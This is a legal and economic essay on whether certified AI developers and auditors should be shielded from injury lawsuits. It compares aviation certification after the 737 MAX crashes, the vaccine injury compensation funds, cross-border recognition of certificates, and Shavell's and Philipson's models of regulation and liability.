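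In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), a passenger was injured in the crash of a small aircraft that its owner had built from a kit. An inspector for the Popular Flying Association, a body for amateur flyers, had certified the aircraft fit to fly, although its propeller allegedly did not suit its gearbox. The inspector and the association relied on *Marc Rich*, but the Court of Appeal held that they owed the passenger a duty of care. He had suffered bodily injury, he could not check the aircraft himself, and the owner could not lawfully have flown it without the certificate. No international agreement had already divided the risk between the passenger and the inspector.

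Strangers killed in an AI disaster would resemble the passenger more than the cargo owners, since they would have had no contract with anyone involved and no reason to insure against the model. However, the inspector in *Perrett* had approved one aircraft, whereas an auditor approves a model or a company's procedures, and the resulting harm could reach almost anyone. An English court might limit the auditor's duty for that reason. A Grenfell claimant who sued the British Board of Agrément would face the same difficulty, because the Board certified a panel for general sale and never assessed the tower.

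### When the certifier has a shield too

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would shield the certifiers (IVOs) from liability. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, developers who broke its rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, but that money would go to the government, not victims. The draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate how developers build AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that it would leave laws of general applicability in place, and these include ordinary injury law. Victims could therefore probably still sue the developer.

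Shielding auditors has some merit. An auditor's fee is tiny compared with the damage a frontier model might do, and no insurer would sell the auditor billions of dollars of coverage. A cautious firm might refuse the work or hedge every finding until its reports were useless, as Lord Steyn feared classification societies would. If no firm would audit without a shield, denying one would leave the public with no audits and no auditor to sue.

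The danger comes from combining a shield for IVOs with one for developers. Suppose Congress passes the federal draft with a complete shield for IVOs and adds the developer's defence from California's March 2025 bill. An IVO certifies a model after failing to run a cyberattack test that its own audit plan requires. Five months later, a man uses the model to take over the controls of a regional gas network. The explosions kill 120 people, and the families' losses total $360 million, or $3 million per death.

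The attacker has no money. The developer shows its certificate, and the judge dismisses the claim against it. The IVO invokes its own shield, so nobody has to answer in court for the missing test. The families then sue the federal agency that licensed the IVO, but *Varig* protects agencies' decisions about how closely to supervise auditors. Only the gas company is left. If it has $50 million of insurance and little else, and the families can prove that it neglected its own security, they recover about 14% of their losses. If its security was reasonable, they recover nothing.

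Taking away only the IVO's shield would help the families little. If the IVO had $20 million of insurance, they could recover at most another 6%, and they would spend years proving that the missing test would have changed the result. TÜV Rheinland was a useful defendant because it was a large international company, but an IVO might be a small nonprofit or start-up that is judgment-proof, meaning it has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. Taking away the developer's shield would help far more, because the developer is the party likely to have $360 million.

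A legislature could address this by requiring auditors to carry insurance. EU law requires notified bodies to have liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability. A law for IVOs could do the same and cap what an auditor owes for ordinary mistakes, while leaving it fully liable for skipping a required test. This would meet much of the concern that liability frightens auditors, and would keep some pressure on them to test properly. The insurance would still not be enough on its own to pay for a catastrophe.

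### The fund for vaccine injuries

Congress has sometimes replaced lawsuits with a public fund. In the early 1980s, more parents sued the makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which they blamed for seizures and brain damage. Parents filed nine suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the middle of the decade. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

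The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a compensation programme, which opened in 1988. A vaccine tax funds it, now at 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. An injured person files a claim against the government, and a federal judicial officer called a special master decides it. The claimant does not have to prove fault. If the injury appears in an official table and began within the period listed there, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. Otherwise, the claimant must prove that the vaccine caused the injury. The programme pays for medical care and lost earnings, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. It also pays lawyers, even for many unsuccessful claims.

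Claimants have to use the programme first. They may then reject its decision and sue the manufacturer, but the Act bars liability for side effects that were "unavoidable" if the company made the vaccine properly and gave adequate warnings. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court considered whether a family could still claim that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine.

Hannah Bruesewitz was six months old when she received Lederle's combined vaccine in April 1992. She began having seizures within a day and developed a lasting seizure disorder and developmental delay. Her parents applied to the programme in 1995, a month after the government had removed her seizure disorder from the table, so they had to prove that the vaccine had caused her injuries. The special master rejected the claim, though the programme paid $126,800 towards their legal fees and costs. They then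 sued Lederle's successor, Wyeth, arguing that it had kept selling an old design when a safer one was available.

The Court ruled against them by six votes to two. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that the Act listed manufacture and warnings, but not design, as grounds for suing, which suggested that Congress meant to bar design claims. On his reading, a side effect was "unavoidable" if it came with the company's chosen design. He described the Act as a bargain in which manufacturers paid for a quick compensation scheme and were protected from expensive litigation. Justice Sotomayor, joined in dissent by Justice Ginsburg, thought a manufacturer should have to show that a better design could not have avoided the side effect. She warned that nobody would now make manufacturers improve their vaccines as science advanced, since the FDA approves designs but does not look for the safest one.

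The dissent identified a real drawback, since the programme shielded the manufacturer without compensating Hannah's family, but many other claimants have been paid. By mid-2025, according to the Health Resources and Services Administration, which runs the programme, people had filed about 28,000 claims. Special masters had found about 12,000 eligible for payment and dismissed about 13,000, so nearly half of the decided claims succeeded. Payments totalled more than $5 billion, an average of over $400,000 per successful claim. The government settled roughly 60% of the successful claims without accepting that the vaccine was to blame.

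### The fund that rarely pays

The same agency runs the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which covers vaccines, drugs and devices for public health emergencies. Congress set it up under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, which gives manufacturers, distributors and the people who administer these products almost complete immunity from injury suits. The one exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the claimant must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Covid vaccines came under this programme, not the older one.

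The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that by June 2024 the countermeasures programme had received about 13,000 claims. The programme had decided about a quarter of them and found fewer than 100 eligible for compensation. It had paid about $6.5 million, mostly for injuries from the 2009 swine flu vaccine.

| | Vaccine programme (1986) | Countermeasures programme (2005) |
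|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Special masters, with appeals to the courts | Health department officials, with no appeal to a court |
| Deadline | Three years from the first symptom | One year from receiving the product |
| Proof | Presumption for injuries in the table; otherwise more likely than not | Presumption for a few products with a table; otherwise "compelling, reliable, valid" medical and scientific evidence |
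| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | None |
| Lawyers' fees | Paid by the programme, even for many losing claims | Not paid |
| Source of money | Tax on each dose | Funds that Congress provides |
| Share of decided claims that succeeded | Nearly half | About 3% |

Neither programme requires claimants to prove fault, so that cannot explain the gap. The threat of lawsuits cannot explain it either, because the vaccine programme kept paying large sums after *Bruesewitz* closed off the main route to court in 2011.

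The rules of proof explain more. Most of the countermeasures money went to people who had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after the swine flu vaccine. Researchers had studied that link for decades, and the department had listed the syndrome in a table for pandemic flu vaccines. It had published no such table for Covid vaccines by the time of the audit, so each claimant had to meet a demanding standard of proof while scientists were still gathering the evidence. Some people also missed the one-year deadline because they had not yet heard of the programme or a doctor had not yet connected their illness with the vaccine.

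Access to lawyers probably matters almost as much. The department rejected many claims because they were late or lacked medical records, problems a lawyer would usually solve. Few lawyers will take such a case when the programme doesn't pay legal fees and the claimant can receive nothing for pain and suffering. An official at the department that promotes the vaccines also decides the claims, and no judge can correct the decision.

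Some of the difference may come from the claims, because Covid vaccines went to hundreds of millions of people in a short time, and many of them would have fallen ill anyway. The programme had received only about 500 claims in its first decade, so its small staff was unprepared for thousands. Nobody knows how many of the failed claims would have succeeded before a special master.

A fund for AI harm would be difficult to model on the vaccine programme, because the programme's injury table is based on years of medical studies and no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. Vaccine injuries are also rare and spread over time, so a small tax can cover them, but a single AI disaster could bring thousands of claims in one day, before the fund had collected much money.

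## What happens when the victims live outside the country that issued the certificate?

Few of the 346 people who died in the two 737 MAX crashes were American, and neither aircraft belonged to an American airline. Indonesia had accepted the FAA's approval of the design after four of its officials spent ten days at Boeing. The families of the Lion Air victims then faced obstacles unrelated to the certificate. The airline pressed them to give up their right to sue in exchange for about $92,000, Boeing could ask American judges to send their cases to Indonesia, and a 1920 American law limited their claims and denied them a jury in federal court.

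A treaty could add another obstacle by making a certificate from one country a defence in the courts of every member country. The main published proposals for international AI rules do not include this rule, though governments and developers would have reasons to want it.

### How a certificate crosses a border

Each airliner needs its own certificate of airworthiness as well as the type certificate for its design. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards for airworthiness. Article 33, in ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000), requires member states to recognise a certificate of airworthiness from the country of registration if that country's requirements at least equal those standards. A MAX registered in Ethiopia could therefore fly to Nairobi without Kenyan officials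 examining its design.

Before an airline can register a new foreign aircraft model at home, its own country's aviation authority normally has to approve the design too. The authority does this by validation, which means reviewing the work of the manufacturer's home authority instead of starting again. According to Canada's House of Commons transport committee, Canadian officials review the certification decisions of the manufacturer's home country and must make sure that the aircraft meets Canadian standards.

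Agreements between pairs of governments keep these reviews short. Under the 2008 US–EU agreement, published by the FAA, each side certifies only designs by applicants in its own territory, and the other side validates them. The Government Accountability Office says the agreement helped bring the two systems close together. As early as 1982, the FAA warned in its advisory circular *AC 21-18* that without such agreements manufacturers could face a "substantial, unnecessary burden of repetitive certification testing" in each importing country.

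### What the other authorities checked

Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, described the country's validation of the MAX in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). Indonesia sent a team leader and three inspectors, for engines, avionics and flight testing, to Boeing near Seattle from 3 to 12 April 2017. Officials from Malaysia, Japan and the United Arab Emirates were there at the same time for the same purpose. Boeing presented the aircraft's systems, including MCAS, and the visitors discussed the FAA's certification papers. The Indonesians ran out of time and asked for more. They ended up with nine additional items, among them a bilingual placard, ditching requirements and a test of a door on the auxiliary power unit. None concerned MCAS. Indonesia issued its approval in May.

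The KNKT later found that Boeing's simulator tests of an MCAS failure moved the stabiliser but did not reproduce the false sensor reading behind it, so the pilots never faced the other alarms that the same fault would set off. Four visitors with ten days to review a whole airliner had little chance of discovering this. Indonesia's design standards for airliners also matched the American ones, so they would have missed the same hazards.

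Europe had far more staff but had also been checking less. Patrick Ky, who ran the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), told the European Parliament that the policy had been to reduce the agency's involvement in FAA-approved projects "more and more", according to The National's *Europe pledges closer scrutiny of future US jets*.

Several foreign aviation authorities had relied on the FAA to approve the MAX, but they grounded it before the FAA did. China and Indonesia did so on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU followed on 12 March, while the FAA was still saying it saw no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March.

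The foreign regulators then became much more thorough. Indonesia and eight other foreign authorities supplied members to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, whose 28 specialists spent about five months on the flight controls alone, including two weeks reviewing compliance documents at Boeing. Ky predicted that other authorities would want a "second opinion" on FAA findings (AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019)), and EASA said it would take a larger part in certifying American, Canadian and Brazilian designs. If EASA had done so earlier, it might have questioned the four-second assumption about pilots, but nobody can know.

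### Releases in Indonesia

The Lion Air flight was domestic, and a 2011 ministerial regulation set compensation at up to 1.25 billion rupiah for each passenger killed. Families did not have to prove that anyone was at fault (Tempo's *Lion Air Crash Victim's Family Sends Demand Letter* (2019)).

A few weeks after the crash, Lion Air employees brought relatives to a hotel conference room and offered them 1.3 billion rupiah, or $91,600, if they signed a form. According to Star Tribune's *Victims' families pressed to sign deal*, the form committed them not to sue Lion Air, its insurers and financial backers, or Boeing. The families were already entitled to all but 50 million rupiah of the money, or about $3,500. Companies usually, and reasonably, ask for a release when they settle a claim, but here the families would get only that extra $3,500 for giving up claims that included those against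 Boeing, which later paid other Lion Air families more than a million dollars each.

One widow said she was told she could have the money within an hour or two of signing. She refused, but about 50 families are believed to have accepted (BBC, *Families 'cheated of Boeing crash compensation'*). Others protested in Jakarta that the offer restricted their rights (The Jakarta Post, *Families protest Lion Air*, 2019).

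The same complaint arose after a Sriwijaya Air flight on an older model of 737 crashed into the Java Sea in 2021. Seventeen families had not completed the compensation process while a lawsuit against Boeing continued. An Indonesian member of parliament suspected that some had not been paid because they refused to agree not to sue the airline (The Jakarta Post's *House scrutinizes no-lawsuit deal in Sriwijaya crash victims compensation* (2022)).

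### Would an American court hear the case?

Families who kept their rights wanted to sue in the United States, where Boeing had its headquarters and records and where damages are much higher. American judges may dismiss a case that they think a foreign court is better placed to hear, under a doctrine called *forum non conveniens*. The leading decision, *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), concerned a light aircraft built in Pennsylvania that crashed in Scotland and killed six people, all Scottish. The Supreme Court let the trial judge send the case to Scotland, although Scottish law was less favourable to the families. It also held that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less weight than an American claimant's.

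Boeing could make the same argument about Indonesia, which probably made Lion Air families willing to settle for less. The families of the Ethiopian victims no longer faced this risk after 2021, when Boeing admitted liability to them and agreed not to contest their right to sue in Illinois.

### The Death on the High Seas Act

By May 2023 only two Lion Air suits remained, over the deaths of Liu Chandra, an Indonesian businessman, and Andrea Manfredi, an Italian entrepreneur and professional cyclist, according to *In re Lion Air Flight JT 610 Crash* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2023). Boeing and two suppliers asked the judge to apply the Death on the High Seas Act, because the aircraft had hit the water about 18 miles from the coast. He agreed, and in August 2024 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld his ruling.

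Congress passed the Act in 1920 to help bereaved families. Until then, relatives of people who died on the high seas, beyond any country's territorial waters, generally had no claim. These included the families of the *Titanic*'s victims. The Act lets a spouse, parent, child or dependent relative recover for their own losses. The Supreme Court has since held that the Act displaces every other claim over such a death, including the estate's usual claim for what the victim suffered.

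The Lion Air plane flew erratically for several minutes before it crashed. The passengers' families argued that they could at least claim for suffering while the plane was still over land. The judges found it hard to see how this could be separate from a claim for suffering over water minutes later, and rejected it. Claims for lost property failed too. Since an amendment in 2000, the Death on the High Seas Act has allowed relatives of people killed in commercial air crashes to recover for loss of care and companionship, but it rules out punitive damages.

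The families also lost their right to a jury. The Act provides for "a civil action in admiralty", and in federal court a judge normally decides admiralty cases alone. The Seventh Circuit relied on that wording and on decades of consistent rulings that Congress had left undisturbed. State courts let juries decide claims under the Act. Chandra's representative had sued in state court, but Boeing moved the case to federal court. The judges acknowledged a "potential anomaly" in letting a defendant end the right to a jury this way, and noted that the plaintiff's lawyers might have been able to object. In 2022 a federal judge had refused to let Boeing do the same in a case over the Sriwijaya crash.

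The American Association for Justice, which represents claimants' lawyers, argued in its Supreme Court brief in *Smith v. Boeing* that the ruling violates the constitutional right to a jury. But the appeals court's reading of the statute is the more natural one, and Congress is better placed than the courts to correct the result.

The Ethiopian aircraft crashed on land, so the Act did not apply to it.

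| | Lion Air, 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 189 | 157 |
| Claim for the victim's own suffering | Barred | Allowed |
| Who sets damages in federal court | A judge | A jury |
| Reported sums | $91,600 for families who signed the early release; at least $1.2 million each in the first settlements with Boeing | Jury awards of $28.45 million, $29 million and nearly $50 million; settlements mostly confidential |

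The $1.2 million figure comes from a September 2019 Reuters report and was for a passenger without dependants, so many families will have received more. Jury awards and settlements are hard to compare because a family that settles avoids the risk and delay of a trial, and the victims' earnings differed. Even so, the smallest of the three awards was more than 20 times the Lion Air minimum, and Lion Air families had neither a jury nor an admission of liability when they began to settle.

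Families of the Lion Air crash victims also objected to the Justice Department's 2025 agreement with Boeing, according to the South China Morning Post's *Families of Indonesian Lion Air crash victims say proposed Boeing deal*.

### Should a certificate limit liability in every country?

Recognition of a certificate under the Chicago Convention determines where an aircraft may fly, but it does not protect the manufacturer from a claim for damages. Suppose twenty countries sign an AI treaty that does both, so that a certificate from one member allows a model to be used in all twenty and gives its developer a complete defence in their courts. An American agency certifies a model. An operator in Ghana, another member, uses it to manage a dam, the model opens the gates at the wrong time, and 150 people downstream drown. Their families sue the developer in Accra. The developer produces its American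 certificate, and the Ghanaian judge has to dismiss the case.

There are good arguments for such a treaty. A developer would have to satisfy one standard instead of twenty and would not have to repeat expensive tests in every market. The visits to Boeing in April 2017 suggest that duplicate reviews by small teams add little safety. A well-staffed international body might protect Ghana better than four inspectors of its own. The shield would also give governments a reason to join, because developers would press for membership and countries with no AI industry would gain a vote on the standard. A treaty with inspections but no shield might attract few of the countries that matter.

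The main objection is that the families in Ghana had no say in the American certificate. They could not vote for the officials who issued it, and those officials answer to a public that benefits from the developer's jobs and taxes. If the treaty copied the US–EU aviation rule, each developer would go to its home authority, which has the strongest national interest in approving the model. If developers could choose their certifier, they would tend to choose the most lenient one. Some members would also be worse at certifying models than others. ICAO's *Study on the Safety and Security Aspects of Economic Liberalization* reported that many member states had trouble with safety oversight, citing audits of 181 countries between 1999 and 2004.

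The families could not sue the American certifier instead. The Federal Tort Claims Act bars claims over discretionary decisions and claims that arise in a foreign country. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that the foreign-country exclusion covers any injury suffered abroad, even if the mistake was made in the United States.

Supporters could reply that Ghana's parliament would have ratified the treaty, and that every national shield also binds people who opposed it. That answer is fair if Ghana joined freely, but weaker if it signed to avoid losing access to the best models. Ratification also would not help Ghana after a disaster the way the right to ground an aircraft helped Indonesia. Ghana could stop using the model at once, but the families would already have lost their claims unless the treaty restored those claims when a certificate proved unsound.

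### What the published proposals would do

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies or models. A country would earn its certificate by enforcing agreed standards on its own developers, and members would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries. Access to trade would reward compliance, so there would be no need to encourage it by limiting victims' claims.

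The EU's AI Act of 2024 allows something closer to aviation's mutual recognition. Under article 39, assessment bodies from a country that has an agreement with the EU may carry out the checks the Act requires. Their approval would let a system onto the European market, but the Act does not affect people's rights to compensation under product liability law. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires its members to provide remedies when AI systems violate human rights and contains no defence for compliant developers.

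The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have let courts presume that a company's breach of certain safety duties caused an AI system's harmful output. Complying with those duties would not have shielded the company from claims.

Illinois's SB 3444 came closest to a cross-border shield. Under its option of accepting EU safety requirements, people in Illinois could have lost their claims partly because of rules written in Brussels.

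Nuclear power offers a precedent for limiting liability by treaty. The Vienna Convention of 1963 lets a member state cap what the operator of a nuclear plant owes after an accident, and generally requires victims in other member states to sue in the country where the accident happened. In exchange, the operator must carry insurance or other financial security and is liable without proof of fault, even if it held a licence and followed every safety rule.

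## What is the case for a safe harbour, and does the evidence support it?

Supporters of a shield make four main arguments. Expert regulators judge risk better than juries do. Lawsuits on top of good regulation raise prices without making anyone safer. Unpredictable suits drive useful products off the market. AI developers will accept outside checks in return for legal protection.

The best evidence for a shield comes from vaccines. After Congress replaced most lawsuits over childhood vaccines with a public fund, the price of the vaccine that had faced the most lawsuits fell by about a third, and newer vaccines drew no more reports of side effects than older ones. But that shield came with compensation for injured people, and research on medical devices suggests that lawsuits make later products safer. Economic theory also supports using regulation and liability together, because a regulator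 rarely knows enough to require every precaution worth taking.

### Do experts judge risk better than juries?

The case for experts over juries starts with Justice Scalia's point in *Riegel* that a jury does not see the patients a product has helped. Supporters add that juries in fifty states may contradict one another, and that drug makers who fear jury verdicts will add so many warnings that patients stop reading them.

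The economist W. Kip Viscusi has supplied some of the evidence for this view. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, summarise his experiment in which judges preferred older products with well-known hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. He has also written about hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an injury that anyone should have seen it coming. Both are reasons to distrust courts on novel products, but they do not show that regulators do better. Officials may also prefer familiar hazards, since the public blames them more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one.

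Justice Stephen Breyer took a more cautious position in his separate opinion in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the 2009 case about the label on an anti-nausea drug. He wrote that injury suits sometimes help the FDA by uncovering hazards and sometimes interfere with a label it has carefully written, but he did not claim that agencies judge better than juries. He also noted the argument that suits can raise prices until sick people cannot get the drugs they need. He suggested that the FDA could determine when suits help and when they hinder, and write its conclusions into regulations that might override state law.

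Breyer's approach would support a shield only for questions the regulator has examined and decided. In 2006 the FDA claimed a much broader shield, declaring in the introduction to a rule on drug labels that its approval overrode conflicting state law. The majority in *Wyeth* gave the declaration no weight because the agency had not invited comments on it and had reversed its long-held position without a proper explanation.

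The best-known reply to the argument from expertise is a 2008 article by David Kessler, who ran the FDA in the 1990s, and the law professor David Vladeck. They argued that the agency decides on evidence gathered before a drug goes on sale, when few people have taken it. A trial of 1,000 patients has only about a one-in-ten chance of finding even one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. After approval, the company learns of new dangers first, as the *Wyeth* majority later accepted. The FDA also had no general power to subpoena a company's internal records, whereas a claimant's lawyers can demand them. The majority added that the prospect of compensation encourages injured people to come forward with information.

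In *Medical Device Dangers*, Horvath similarly argues that the threat of a lawsuit gives manufacturers a reason to spend money finding out how dangerous their devices are. He links medical devices to as many as 83,000 deaths and 1.7 million injuries in a recent decade.

But courts also depend on regulators for information. From 1999 to 2019 the FDA let makers of about 100 types of device report many malfunctions and injuries in summaries that it did not publish, and it received 5.8 million reports this way. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits became more likely as public reports accumulated, but that the hidden reports made no difference. Claimants' lawyers apparently found their cases through the FDA's public database. Lawsuits can reveal what a regulator has missed, but much less effectively when the regulator keeps its data secret.

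### When does liability only add to the price?

Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010), in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, give the most careful version of the argument that lawsuits can be wasteful. It runs as follows:

1. When buyers underestimate a product's dangers, liability does two useful things. It gives the maker a reason to improve safety, and it raises the price, so that fewer people buy something more harmful than they realise.
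2. A regulator can take over the first job by setting and checking a minimum level of safety. If that minimum is higher than the level the maker would choose out of fear of lawsuits, economists call the standard binding, and lawsuits add no safety.
3. A regulator that also informs buyers about the risks takes over the second job, because they no longer buy too much.
4. All that liability then does is raise the price, so some people who would benefit from the product go without it.

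If the premises hold, a shield leaves people better off overall, even if the regulator has not chosen the ideal standard. If the standard is not binding, a shield lowers both price and safety, and the net effect is unclear. Philipson and colleagues exclude fraud and matters outside the FDA's authority from their argument. They also accept that liability may make up for weak enforcement, so removing it could make products less safe.

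They believe the FDA's standards are usually binding, partly because companies seldom run more clinical trials than the agency demands. That is reasonable evidence about testing before approval, but weaker evidence about the years afterwards, when a company must decide whether to investigate a complaint or strengthen a warning. Wyeth could have strengthened its warning about Phenergan without waiting for permission, but did not.

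The third premise also assumes that the buyer is the person at risk. A patient who knows about a side effect can decide whether the drug is worth it, but someone living near a dam or a gas pipeline has no say in what software its operator buys. When strangers bear the risk, a higher price serves a purpose, because it makes users pay for harm they would otherwise impose on other people.

Philipson and Viscusi had both signed a Supreme Court brief in *Wyeth* supporting preemption. They were therefore not neutral observers, though that does not weaken the logic.

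### Shavell's case for using both

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, published the standard model of regulation and liability in 1984. In his model, each of many firms could cause an accident and can spend money on care to make one less likely. The harm an accident would do varies from firm to firm. Each firm knows how much harm its own accident would do, but the regulator knows only how that harm is distributed across the industry.

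Suppose a firm that spends *x* on care has a probability *p(x)* of causing an accident with harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises the total cost, *x + p(x)h*. A strictly liable firm that always had to pay in full would face exactly that cost, so it would choose the best level. But a firm may escape a lawsuit, or its assets *y* may be worth less than the harm. If victims successfully sue with probability *q* and *y* is less than *h*, the firm minimises *x + q p(x)y* instead, and so spends too little on care.

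A regulator can force such firms to do more, but it cannot see each firm's *h*, so it must set one standard for all of them. The best it can do alone is fit the standard to the average harm. The most dangerous firms then take too little care, and the safest ones spend more than their risk justifies.

Shavell concluded that minimum standards and liability generally work best together. A minimum standard constrains firms that the threat of lawsuits does not deter, and liability pushes firms that know they are unusually dangerous to do more than the standard requires. The standard can then be somewhat lower than it would need to be without liability, which saves safer firms some money.

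In a second article that year, Shavell argued that if complying with the standard protected a firm from liability, no firm would have a financial reason to do more, although some should. By the same reasoning, he argued that a breach should not always make a firm liable, because a firm with an unusually low risk may have had good reason to fall short.

Shavell named the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. A firm that cannot pay for the harm it might cause takes too little care under strict liability, carries on too much of the dangerous activity and has less reason to buy insurance. Liability alone therefore fails for the largest disasters. This is the best argument for regulating dangerous firms in advance, but it does not justify removing liability from firms that can pay.

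### A worked example

Suppose a certified AI model carries a 1% risk of causing $10 billion of harm, which is an expected loss of $100 million. Its developer could spend $30 million on a safeguard that halves the risk. The standard doesn't require the safeguard, but it would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so it is worth the cost.

Assume first that the developer is strictly liable and that the victims always sue. If it can pay $10 billion, the $30 million safeguard cuts its expected damages by $50 million, so it buys the safeguard. A developer with a shield saves nothing, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. A developer with only $4 billion of assets has no financial reason either. It can lose at most $4 billion, so halving the risk saves it $20 million, which is less than the safeguard costs.

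Negligence changes the result for the poorer developer, as Shavell pointed out. A court that compares costs with risks would find it careless to skip a $30 million safeguard that prevents $50 million of expected harm. A developer that buys the safeguard owes nothing even if the harm occurs. If the poorer developer skips the safeguard, it runs a 1% risk of losing its $4 billion in assets, an expected loss of $40 million, so it buys. It would stop buying only if its assets fell below $3 billion. Negligence can therefore motivate some companies that are too poor for strict liability to motivate. But the court has to learn about the safeguard and judge it correctly, and a careful developer's victims receive nothing.

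If the standard requires the safeguard, every certified developer has to buy it, with or without the shield. This is the situation Philipson and colleagues have in mind. The remaining 0.5% risk still means $50 million of expected harm, and the shield moves that cost from the developer to the victims.

| Situation | Does the developer buy the safeguard? | Expected harm | Expected payment to victims |
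|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, can pay in full | Yes, it saves $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Shield | No, it saves nothing | $100 million | None |
| Strict liability, $4 billion of assets | No, it saves $20 million | $100 million | $40 million |
| Negligence, $4 billion of assets | Yes, it saves $40 million | $50 million | None |
| Standard requires it, with a shield | Yes | $50 million | None |
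| Standard requires it, strict liability, can pay in full | Yes | $50 million | $50 million |

Even a good standard goes out of date. Suppose that six months after certification, the developer's engineers discover a $5 million fix that would cut the remaining risk by a fifth, preventing $10 million of expected harm. A strictly liable developer that can pay damages in full would buy the fix, but a shielded developer would gain nothing from it unless the regulator heard of it and changed the standard.

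In a 2024 paper on injury law and AI risk, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to deter developers that could never pay for a catastrophe. He argued for punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer had been running a risk too large to insure. In the example, the developer with $4 billion of assets would not have to pay for $60 million of the $100 million expected harm. Suppose the same flaw also has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident first. An award of $600 million for that accident would add $60 million to the developer's expected costs. If the safeguard also halves the chance of the minor accident, it now saves the developer an expected $50 million, so the developer buys it.

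American courts could not easily make such awards today. Most states reserve punitive damages for conduct much worse than carelessness, and the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the minor accident did $20 million of damage, Weil's remedy would require punitive damages of 30 times that amount. But a shield that covered injuries of every size would rule the remedy out altogether.

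### Vaccines: lower prices, and what happened to safety

Philipson and colleagues tested their theory on the vaccine compensation programme that Congress set up after the lawsuits of the 1980s. They reasoned that if FDA standards were binding, removing most liability should lower prices and leave safety unchanged.

One childhood vaccine protected against diphtheria and tetanus, and another also protected against whooping cough. The whooping cough ingredient attracted nearly all the lawsuits. In 1975 a dose of the first vaccine cost 74 cents and a dose of the second cost 76 cents, and the gap stayed small until 1982. Lawsuits then multiplied, and by 1986 liability costs made up nearly 96% of the second vaccine's price.

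The programme began in October 1988. By 1995 the price of that vaccine had fallen by 34%, excluding the tax that funds the programme. Prices of vaccines against measles, mumps and rubella fell by 22% to 31%. Over the same period, the prices of two vaccines that had attracted few lawsuits stayed level or rose, so a general fall in vaccine prices is unlikely to explain the pattern. Philipson and colleagues report similar results with the tax included. They estimate that buyers and sellers of the whooping cough vaccine gained about 11%, though that figure depends on an assumption about how strongly demand responds to price.

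The evidence on safety is much weaker. The researchers counted an average of 15.4 reported side effects per 100,000 children of the recommended age for five vaccines introduced before the programme, and 9.3 for eight introduced later. The difference could have been chance. The reports came from a national database where anyone can file one, and nobody checks whether the vaccine caused the problem. The researchers also compared different vaccines against different diseases, not the same vaccine with and without liability. The database began in 1990, so it contains no reports from the years of heavy litigation.

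Philipson and colleagues also argue that the older vaccines cannot have become less safe, because the makers did not change their design. But the Bruesewitz family complained that a maker had kept an old design when a safer one was available. A safer whooping cough vaccine reached the American market in the 1990s, after the shield was in place. So the shield did not stop improvement, though the earlier lawsuits may have encouraged the work.

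The study shows convincingly that lawsuits were an expensive way of compensating people. It cites an estimate that vaccine makers spent between $7 and $22 on legal and administrative costs for every dollar an injured person received. From 1989 to 2009 the programme paid about $2.3 billion to claimants and about $140 million to lawyers. These figures support replacing lawsuits with a well-run fund, but not a shield without a fund, such as Michigan's.

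### Do lawsuits drive useful products away?

In 1990 the Harvard economist Michael Porter wrote that American product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". The clearest case for his view began that year, when Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt. The FDA had allowed the joints onto the market in 1983, and surgeons later found them breaking up inside patients.

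Vitek could not pay, so patients with its implants sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the business. The 651 lawsuits involved more than 1,600 patients. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost the company more than $40 million.

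DuPont then stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants, and other large suppliers did the same. In a survey for the device industry, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. This put the supply of heart valves and pacemakers at risk, as well as jaw joints.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) measured the damage by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. The comparison left out jaw and breast implants, whose own failures might have discouraged inventors. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign firms, which could get materials from foreign suppliers more easily. The published version (Galasso and Luo, 2022) also reports a large effect on implants and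 none on the suppliers' own inventions.

The 2019 draft estimates the loss from missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. That figure does not subtract the injuries some of those devices would have caused, so it does not measure the net cost of the lawsuits.

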